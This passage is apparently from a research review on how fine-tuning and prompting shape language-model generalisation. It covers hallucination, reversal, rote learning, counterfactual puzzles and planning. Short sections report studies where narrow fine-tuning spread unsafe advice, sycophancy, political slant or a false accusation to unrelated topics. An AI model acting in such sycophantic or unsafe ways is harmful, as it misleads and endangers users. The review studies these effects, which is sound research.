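Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at epoch 50. The pattern also held for seven kinds of question absent from training, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at answering who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts was smaller on these questions, at −3.0.

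Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. But accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from the catastrophic forgetting suspected in some medical models. Another possible explanation comes from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), in which Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County might give "Hubbard County" as the location of other places.

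Changing the unknown answers to "I don't know" avoided most of the damage. With a half-and-half mixture, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, with the same accuracy at epoch 50. Its errors fell, but its correct answers also fell, from 43.0% of all questions to about 36%, because it had learned to decline some questions it could have answered.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in LLaMA-7B, which did better after fine-tuning on facts it knew than after fine-tuning on unknown facts or a mix of both. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also chose fine-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

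### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A developer can put new facts in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave to several possible answers. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated many facts and very long prompts made the model less accurate.

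When Berglund and colleagues' data on celebrities was in the prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although a model that knew nothing about these people would have scored 25% by guessing among the four names on offer. The fine-tuned model did worse because of a memorised habit. It always preferred a name that had followed a description in training, whatever description was in the question. A forecaster that confidently recalls the wrong outcome can also do worse than one that knows nothing about the event.

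Lampinen and colleagues also tested simple deductions with nonsense words. The model had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy above chance, but putting the statements in the prompt worked much better. Some of the success after fine-tuning may have come from word association. A model trained on text that often pairs X with Y, and Y with Z, may connect X with Z without any logic, and this association gives wrong answers when "all" changes to "some".

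Their largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. It copied the structure of real knowledge but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Fine-tuning on this dataset did produce some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. For example, if a model is trained on the statements that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second gives it another route to the conclusion that an eagle is a bird. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the broader category, and putting the data in the prompt barely helped with these.

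Because the model reasons better from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues used it to write extra training data:

1. They gave it one sentence at a time, with examples of how to rephrase and reverse it. From "trillips are taller than zax", for instance, follows "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. They put the whole training set in the prompt and asked the model to write out everything that followed from one document in combination with the others.
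3. They added these inferences to the original data and fine-tuned the model on both.

On the celebrity reversals, the fine-tuned model now did about as well as the model with the data in its prompt, and on the nonsense categories it often did better. Berglund and colleagues had also trained on many paraphrases, but all of them kept the original order. For reversals, training on one wording in the reverse order therefore helps more than training on 30 in the original order.

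The remedy puts the reversed facts in the training data so that the model can memorise them too, but it does not teach the model to reverse facts itself. This works well if the developer can predict which kinds of inference users will need. The inferences must also be correct, because fine-tuning would teach a wrong one as fact. That risk is small for "taller" and "shorter", where the answer follows from the sentence alone, but much greater for conclusions drawn from a patient's notes.

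### Memorising first, learning the meaning later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated memorising a fact from learning how to use it. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother or a book and its author. Training had two phases:

1. The model memorised the pairs, joined by a token with no meaning, here written as X. One training example was "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". Each relation had its own token.
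2. The model trained on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with the answer "Cody Ross".

The test questions covered pairs that had appeared only in the first phase, such as "Angela Becker X Lisa Medina". The model had never seen a question about Angela Becker or any statement that Lisa Medina was her mother.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered 36% of differently worded questions correctly after 20 epochs of the first phase. One epoch of the second phase, with 50 pairs per relation and one question wording, raised this to 76%. With ten wordings it reached 91%. After training on English questions, the model also answered well in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It rarely gave the memorised name when asked an unrelated question about the same person, so it had learned which relation X stood for rather than just repeating the associated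 name. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved.

More memorisation led to better transfer. For the relation between books and authors, Wu and colleagues varied the number of epochs in the first phase and the number of pairs in the second:

| Epochs of memorising | Pairs used with a question | Accuracy, trained wording | Accuracy, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 38% | 35% |
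| 6 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 50 | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% |

In the last two rows, eight epochs on a single question and answer were enough for the model to apply the new wording to the other 99 pairs. Consistent with this account, the second phase made the model's internal representation of X more similar to its representations of questions about the same relation, including wordings it had not seen. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.71, while the similarity to unrelated questions stayed at 0.50. When Wu and colleagues left out X and had the model memorise only the two names side by side, it could not generalise.

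These results suggest that memorisation and generalisation are not opposites. To answer the question about Angela Becker, the model needs both the stored pair and the general meaning of X. Further repetition, which developers often avoid as overfitting, made the stored pairs easier for the model to use in new ways.

But the model learned only to give memorised answers to questions worded in a new way. It learned nothing that would help it work out the mother of someone absent from the first phase. Similarly, a model that had memorised share-price moves could presumably state them in new words or another language without being any better at forecasting. Success with new wordings therefore cannot show that a model has learned a pattern that holds for new episodes.

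The method was also much weaker when the question required an inference. When the second phase included reversed questions about some of the mother-child pairs, accuracy on reversed questions about the other pairs rose from 0% to 26%. Accuracy was 1% with ordinary SFT and 100% with the facts in the prompt. For questions that combined two facts, such as where a given woman's child had studied, accuracy was 14% after up to 15 epochs of memorising, 36% after 20, and 95% with both facts in the prompt.

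Wu and colleagues found that their training left unrelated knowledge intact, unlike the long training on unknown facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues think this is because X has no earlier meaning for the training to disturb. The order of the two phases may also matter, because the facts are already familiar to the model when the question-and-answer training begins, and Gekhman and colleagues found that familiar examples did little harm.

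The same process can spread a false meaning. After a model had memorised 100 mother-child pairs, Wu and colleagues trained it on statements that the mother was abusing the child in 50 of them. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still correctly answering who the mother was.

### When a narrow dataset changes unrelated answers

In that case the new meaning spread only to pairs of the same kind. Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects that never appear in the data. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names acted as if it were in the 19th century, an effect they called weird generalisation.

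A model trained on outdated bird names could learn at least two patterns, such as using old names for birds or answering as a person of that period would. Both lower the training loss, and asking more questions about birds would not show which one the model had learned. People find such side effects hard to predict. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that machine-learning researchers identified a behaviour caused by a dataset in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

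Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, looked for this effect in data that a company might use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for four epochs on 200 economics questions, using answers that favoured free markets in one version and leaned left in another. Both sets of answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. Each model's answers on topics such as criminal justice and the environment then shifted in the same political direction as its training answers. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a routine check of general ability would have missed the change.

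Graham and colleagues also asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme political views, and used another model to score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1:

| Model | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on right-leaning answers also became more extreme on left-wing questions, so the political slant of the training data cannot explain the whole change. Fine-tuning also seems to have made both models more likely to go along with leading questions.

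Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its views in the same direction, but by less. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a 2026 follow-up to Betley and colleagues' work, found that examples in the prompt reproduced some of the effects but not the one from bird names. Prompting produced narrower generalisation than fine-tuning here, although it had produced wider generalisation on reversals. The follow-up also tested whether adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt could undo the changes caused by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was about 68% for a model saved after two epochs of fine-tuning and about 14% after five.

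The size of the spread may be easier to predict than its content. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed approximately the same line across models and training settings:

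$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. With illustrative values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the home repair rate would be 61%.

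LoRA and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, barely changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues measured behaviours that the training answers displayed openly, so it is unknown whether the same line would predict how far training on a set of bird names changes a model's answers about other things.

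## Logic puzzles with changed names, facts or conditions

The answer to a logic puzzle follows from its text alone, so a tester who changes one condition can compute the exact new answer. Edited hospital records don't have exact answers in this way.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, which they call counterfactual tasks. One was two-digit addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. The units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so the 3 is written down and the 1 is carried. The next column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 62.

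The procedure is the same in both bases, so a model that has learned addition as a general method should do about equally well in each. It could still fail because it doesn't understand what "base 9" means. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that follows a given one, such as 20 after 18 in base 9.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. The models consistently did worse under the changed conditions, and in some arithmetic tests their accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero. On most tasks they still did better than guessing. In arithmetic, how common a base is seemed to matter more than how close it is to 10, because the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing,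 than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some of the gap may be because the changed tasks are harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base 7, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest combination, with 40% of problems on average still unsolved after 32 attempts. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the unsolved share rose from 6% with three-digit numbers to 74% with four-digit numbers.

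Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the 40% does not measure the effect of an unusual base alone. All eight models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which can probably do considerably better.

### Knights and Knaves

Base-9 addition tests habits that a model acquired in pretraining. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied what fine-tuning adds. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

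Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ann is a knight, Ben is a knave. If Ann is a knave, her statement is false and Ben is a knight. Either way, exactly one of them is a knight, so Ben's statement is false. Ben is therefore the knave and Ann is the knight.

If Ben instead says "we are not both knights", there is still exactly one knight, so his statement is true. Ben is therefore the knight and Ann the knave. A model that had memorised the original answer would get both people wrong.

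Xie and colleagues' memorisation score combines accuracy with failure after a small change of this kind:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{still correct after the change}}{\text{total}}$$

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 50 of those 90 after the change, CR is 0.56 and the score is 0.40. A score near zero can mean either that the model reasons reliably or that it solves nothing, so the score should be read together with Acc.

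A high score does not prove memorisation either. A model that has memorised nothing but solves any puzzle with probability 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Comparing scores on training puzzles and new ones helps, because unreliable reasoning should affect both equally.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for five. They trained a separate model for each group size from two to eight people, mostly on 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people and were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, so the models had memorised many of the puzzles. Changing a statement caused more failures than rewording the puzzle.

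Llama's memorisation score rose to about 80% when Xie and colleagues swapped the definitions, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. This is weak evidence that it had memorised individual puzzles. All the training puzzles had encouraged it to assume that knights are truthful. A model that could solve any ordinary puzzle, but always made that assumption, would misidentify every person after the swap and score 100%.

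The fine-tuned models also got better at new puzzles, even when trained only on final answers without reasoning steps. Training on one group size usually improved accuracy on the others. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. A random guess would be right about once in 256 attempts, and there are around $10^{24}$ possible eight-person puzzles, so neither luck nor recall of the same puzzles can explain the improvement.

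Memorisation and reasoning can increase together, partly because the memorisation score multiplies the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails after a change. Suppose that early in training a model solves 30% of the puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change, for a score of 0.24. Later it solves 90% and fails 60% of those after a change, for a score of 0.54. The score has more than doubled, but the share of puzzles the model solves in both forms has also risen, from 6% to 36%. Xie and colleagues found that, over the epochs, Llama failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after a change, while its memorisation score rose.

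It is less clear what the models learned from the answers. Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the correct parts of those answers, since most still labelled at least one person correctly. But their procedure mislabelled more than half of the people on average, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o-mini improved when up to half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

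*Logic-RL* (2025) used the same memorisation score to compare RL with fine-tuning a model on its own shortest correct answer to each puzzle. Fine-tuning raised the score. RL reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in the score.

### Replacing events with random letters

A puzzle about real things gives a model another way to avoid reasoning, because it can use what it already believes about them. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to prevent this by removing the familiar content. Their method starts from a diagram of how a question and its answer arise:

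$$E \rightarrow X \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $E$ is the set of events it mentions, $S$ is its logical structure and $Y$ is the answer, including any reasoning steps. The events and the structure produce the prompt, but only the structure determines the answer. A question about smoking and lung cancer should have the same answer as one about alarm clocks if both state the same relations and numbers.

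In pretraining text, however, certain events regularly appear with certain conclusions. Most texts that mention both smoking and lung cancer state or imply that one causes the other, so a model can learn to answer "yes" without working through the question. Gui and Ji represent these learned associations with a hidden variable $U$, which is linked to both the events and the answer. The model's prediction is then equivalent to

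$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{e,s,u} P(Y \mid s, u)\,P(e, s, u \mid X)$$

The events in the prompt affect which associations $u$ the model uses, and these associations affect the answer even when the structure $s$ stays the same.

Gui and Ji also argue that bias arises without $U$, because the way people select texts for a dataset makes some events occur more often with some structures. Their formula for this case does not support the claim, because the probabilities of the sets of events, given the prompt and the structure, add up to 1 and the events drop out. The argument therefore depends on $U$, so it holds only if the model has already learned a shortcut from events to answers.

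Causality-aware post-training removes the shortcut in two steps:

1. Find the events. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three worked examples that people have corrected, identifies each event and puts a numbered placeholder in its place. An automatic check repeats this until no identified event remains in the text. Gui and Ji assume that a model can recognise events reliably even if it has misleading beliefs about how they are related.
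2. Replace them with randomly assigned capital letters. The letters have no familiar associations, which breaks the link with $U$. Assigning them at random stops the model from forming new associations, such as always treating A as the cause.

When Gui and Ji assigned the letters in alphabetical order instead, the model improved faster at first but ended up with significantly lower accuracy.

One of their examples concerns a husband, a wife and an alarm clock. The husband affects both the wife and the clock, and the wife also affects the clock. The alarm rings with a probability of 42% if the husband doesn't set it and 51% if he does. Does setting it make the alarm more likely to ring? If the random letters are K for the husband, D for the wife and R for the clock, the question becomes:

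- K affects D and R, and D affects R.
- The probability of R = 1 is 42% when K = 0 and 51% when K = 1.
- Does K = 1 increase the chance of R = 1?

Nothing in the question affects K, so the model can compare the two percentages directly. They differ by 9 percentage points, and the answer is yes. SFT then trains the model on the version with letters, and the developer can include the reasoning steps.

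### Results with 100 training examples

Gui and Ji tested the method on two existing question sets, in which each question has two possible answers. CLadder's questions are about cause and effect, as in the alarm example. PrOntoQA's are about whether a statement is true given a list of facts. For instance, is Wren furry if Wren is a tabby, tabbies are cats, and a chain of further facts leads to the rule that mammals are furry?

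They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 100 examples whose stories fit common sense. The test questions used stories that fit common sense, stories with swapped or changed events that contradicted it, and stories about nonsense words such as "xvua". CLadder already included such altered stories, and Gui and Ji created similar ones for PrOntoQA. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

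| Questions | Training | Fits common sense | Contradicts it | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Original stories, answers only | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 |
| PrOntoQA | Original stories, with reasoning | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 |
| PrOntoQA | Letters, answers only | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| PrOntoQA | Letters, with reasoning | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 |
| CLadder | Original stories, answers only | 67.60 | 60.10 | 55.57 |
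| CLadder | Original stories, with reasoning | 67.98 | 68.85 | 62.70 |
| CLadder | Letters, answers only | 67.21 | 64.42 | 63.57 |
| CLadder | Letters, with reasoning | 75.96 | 77.98 | 69.43 |

On PrOntoQA, the model trained on the original answers got almost every common-sense question right but did little better than guessing when the story contradicted common sense. Training on 90% of the dataset did not help, and its accuracy on those stories was 58.0%. The model trained with letters on the same 90% scored 91.5% on them.

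The results were different on CLadder. With 100 examples, combining letters with reasoning steps worked best. But with 90% of the data, the model scored 95.7% on stories that contradict common sense after training on the original stories with reasoning steps, compared with 94.6% after training with letters. On CLadder, therefore, letters mainly reduced the number of examples the model needed.

The letters also lowered accuracy on PrOntoQA's common-sense stories, by more than 10 points with 100 examples. Gui and Ji write that such losses are consistently within 3%, but on PrOntoQA this holds only for the runs that used 90% of the data. Some loss is to be expected, because familiar associations usually give the right answer in these stories and the letters remove those associations.

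Gui and Ji also replace the events in the test questions, so the fine-tuned model never sees the stories, and every test question looks like a training question. Part of the gain may therefore come from the changed input rather than from what the model learned. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.25% on PrOntoQA stories that contradict common sense and 78% on the nonsense versions. That difference of about 17 points is most of the 22-point gain from using letters on the contradictory stories.

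But changing the input probably does not explain the whole difference. Nonsense stories contain no familiar events under either method, yet the model trained on letters still scored 17.5 points higher on PrOntoQA's nonsense stories with answers only. Testing the ordinary fine-tuned model on questions with letters, and the letter-trained model on the original stories, would help separate the effect of the input from the effect of training.

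The method removes more information than masking company names, which left details that could identify the company. It therefore works only when the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. For example, if letters replaced "chest pain" and "shortness of breath" in a hospital record, a model could no longer use its medical knowledge to make a diagnosis.

### Adding altered copies of the training examples

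Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the familiar words and adds altered copies of training examples with different answers. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied it to a task in which a model labels a sentence as true, false or undetermined based on a description. A model given only the sentence, without the description, was right 61.6% of the time, almost twice the 33.3% expected from guessing. It could do this because the people who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using "nobody is" only in false sentences in the training data.

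Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to make a small change to the description that changed the answer, while keeping the second sentence the same. For example, "The boys are outside" was true of two boys jumping on a trampoline, but adding "inside" to the description made it false. After enough such changes, a phrase in the second sentence no longer predicts the answer. Román Jaimes kept only the altered examples that passed every check by language models. In each epoch, half the training data was pairs of original and altered examples, and the other half was a fresh sample of ordinary examples, to limit forgetting.

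After this training, the model got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the model was ELECTRA-Small, a small text classifier, and the test pairs came from the same rewriting process as the training pairs, so the results might differ for large language models or other kinds of edit.

This approach also depends on knowing the correct answer to each altered example, which is rarely possible with share prices or patients' outcomes.

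### Inferring a hidden value before changing the input

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that tasks like base-9 addition leave out part of counterfactual reasoning. The prompt gives all the conditions, so the model only has to calculate under new ones. It is harder to work out what would have happened if a patient had received another drug, because the answer may depend on unrecorded facts about the patient, some of which can be inferred from what did happen.

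Vashishtha and colleagues turn this into a problem with exact answers by using short programs that contain a hidden number. As an invented example, suppose a program takes an input $x$ and contains a hidden whole number $r$ from 1 to 6. It returns $x + r$ if $r$ is greater than 3, and $x \times r$ otherwise. With $x = 2$, it returned 6. What would it have returned with $x = 5$ and the same $r$?

1. Infer the hidden number from the result (abduction). Both $r = 3$ and $r = 4$ give 6.
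2. Change the input to 5 and keep the hidden number (intervention).
3. Calculate the new result (prediction). It is 15 if $r = 3$ and 9 if $r = 4$, so the full answer is 9 or 15.

If the prompt states that $r = 4$, the model only has to do the calculation. Reasoning models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, solved almost all the programs in this easier form. When the number was hidden, o4-mini gave the complete set of correct answers for 42% to 90% of the programs, depending on their type.

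The training experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the training programs used simple if-else rules, like the example. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the solutions. For RL, only the complete set of correct answers earned a reward. The table gives the percentage of problems that the smallest and largest models answered completely:

| Model | Simple if-else (trained) | Longer if-else | Several hidden numbers | While-loops |
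|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, RL | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 7B, before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| 7B, SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B, RL | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

RL did better than SFT on every type of program absent from training, including with the 3-billion-parameter model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT was far ahead on the trained type but fell behind on the others. RL also improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, while SFT did not.

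In Vashishtha and colleagues' tests on programs, SFT improved all three models when the programs had several hidden numbers, and made little difference on while-loops, which repeat a calculation until a condition is met. These results do not fully support their conclusion that SFT mostly hurts performance once the structure of the problem changes. RL's advantage on while-loops was small in absolute terms, since even the best trained model solved only 10.5%.

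To find out why, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written reasoning. Models trained with RL usually followed the three steps but made calculation errors on harder programs. Models trained with SFT more often abandoned the method, for example by assuming an arbitrary value for the hidden number.

The experiment changed both the training method and the source of the solutions, because the SFT solutions came from a larger model. The methods those solutions covered may also matter. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that RL generalises to new mixtures of problems whatever solution methods they need. SFT does so too if each method needed makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, where $K$ is the number of methods. Solutions to simple if-else programs give a model no practice in tracing a loop, so poor transfer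 to loops would be consistent with this result.

A model trained with RL may still fail to follow an unfamiliar rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, then changed a rule in the test problems. One change put addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the changed ones. In the order-of-operations example, the model ignored the instruction and used the usual order. Chen and colleagues do not report scores on the changed problems before RL, so this habit may come entirely from pretraining, and RL could have weakened or strengthened it.

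## Planning problems from unseen domains

Planning problems also state their rules in the prompt, so a tester can replace all of them instead of changing just one. A model that has learned to plan should be able to read and apply the new rules.

### A truck, a crate and a plan checker

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain defines the possible actions and their rules, and a problem adds objects, a starting state and a goal. In this invented example, a truck and a crate are at depot 1, and the goal is to have the crate at depot 2. The domain has three actions:

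| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load (crate, truck, place) | Crate and truck are at the place | Crate is in the truck | Crate is at the place |
| move (truck, start, end) | Truck is at the start | Truck is at the end | Truck is at the start |
| unload (crate, truck, place) | Crate is in the truck, truck is at the place | Crate is at the place | Crate is in the truck |

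One plan that works is:

1. load crate1 truck1 depot1
2. move truck1 depot1 depot2
3. unload crate1 truck1 depot2

A checking program, usually one called VAL, goes through a plan one action at a time. As Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, an action $a$ is legal in a state $s$ if $s$ contains all its preconditions. It then produces the state

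$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ holds the facts that become false and $\text{add}(a)$ those that become true. The plan is valid if every action is legal and the final state satisfies the goal. If the truck moves before loading the crate, the plan fails because the truck is no longer at depot 1. If the truck only drives back and forth, every action is legal but the crate never arrives.

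### Ten trained domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on planning problems from ten domains used in an international planning competition. They generated 4,000 problems for each domain and set aside a fifth of the problems for validation. A conventional planning program supplied one valid plan per problem. After three epochs of supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains.

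The fine-tuned model solved none of 500 problems from two domains absent from training. The domains were Rover, in which robots on Mars collect samples and images, and Briefcase, which involves carrying objects between places. The model's true success rate on these two domains is therefore very unlikely to exceed 1%.

The model cannot have reached 82.9% by memorising plans, because no test problem was in the training data. But it saw each domain's rules in about 3,200 training problems, so it could have memorised how to act in each domain and ignored the rules in the prompt. Testing it on new problems from the same domains would not reveal this. The training set contains only ten different sets of rules, which gives the model few examples for learning to read unfamiliar ones.

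Some of what the model learned transferred to the unseen domains. It wrote correct PDDL, gave actions the right types of object and rarely broke a precondition. Its plans usually failed because they went in loops or took steps that got no closer to the goal.

Arora and Kambhampati (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model, on Blocksworld, a domain about restacking blocks. An illegal action appeared in 52.5% of its test plans. Adding a second model to reject illegal actions raised GPT-2's success rate from 37.5% to 65.5%. This check would do little for plans that are legal but never reach the goal.

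### The missing score of the untuned model

Belcamino and colleagues do not report how the model performed on Rover and Briefcase before fine-tuning, so its 0% score after fine-tuning could mean either that it never learned to solve these problems or that it lost an ability it already had. They mention only that RL starting from the untuned model very rarely earned a reward, so the untuned model probably wrote few valid plans even in the training domains.

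Results from larger models in the same family suggest that training a model to write plans without reasoning first may be part of the reason for the 0%. Liu and colleagues found that untuned Qwen3.5-9B solved no briefcase problems when it wrote the plan directly, but 38% when it wrote a chain of thought first. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason before answering solved about 4% of their rover problems. These problems differed from Belcamino and colleagues' problems, so the scores are not directly comparable.

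The briefcase domain is not especially hard for a model that has trained on it. After supervised fine-tuning on plans from eight domains, including 3,000 briefcase examples, Qwen3.5-9B solved 90% of new briefcase problems without reasoning steps.

### Renamed symbols and a shorter format

Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants of their model. One used random names for every symbol, one used a shorter plan format, and one added RL with rewards from the plan checker. All three scored 0% on the unseen domains. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on the trained domains, with 100 test problems in each:

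| Domain | Original | Renamed symbols | Short format | RL with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
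| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

The renaming was meant to isolate the role of word meaning, since a model may know from pretraining that "move" changes where something is. Codes such as "a_0" and "o_7" replaced the names of all actions, objects, types and relations, and were reassigned for each problem. The line "move truck1 depot1 depot2" might become "a_2 o_5 o_1 o_3" in one problem, and "a_2" might mean "unload" in the next.

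Replacing "move" with symbols that vary between problems removes both the word's ordinary meaning and its consistent use across thousands of problems. Even if "move" were a nonsense word, a model could learn from repeated use which actions usually come before and after it. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to use "a_2" for "move" in every problem, which would remove only the meaning. Another would be to choose randomly between "move", "drive" and "travel", which would keep the meaning but make the symbol less consistent.

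The average also makes the damage look more widespread than it was. Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%, while the average of the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%. The renamed model also had less training on the format used in its test. It trained on three copies of the data in which the share of renamed problems rose gradually from 0% to 100%, so only about half of its examples, or one and a half epochs' worth, were renamed. For comparison, the original model scored 62.0% after one epoch and 75.2% after two.

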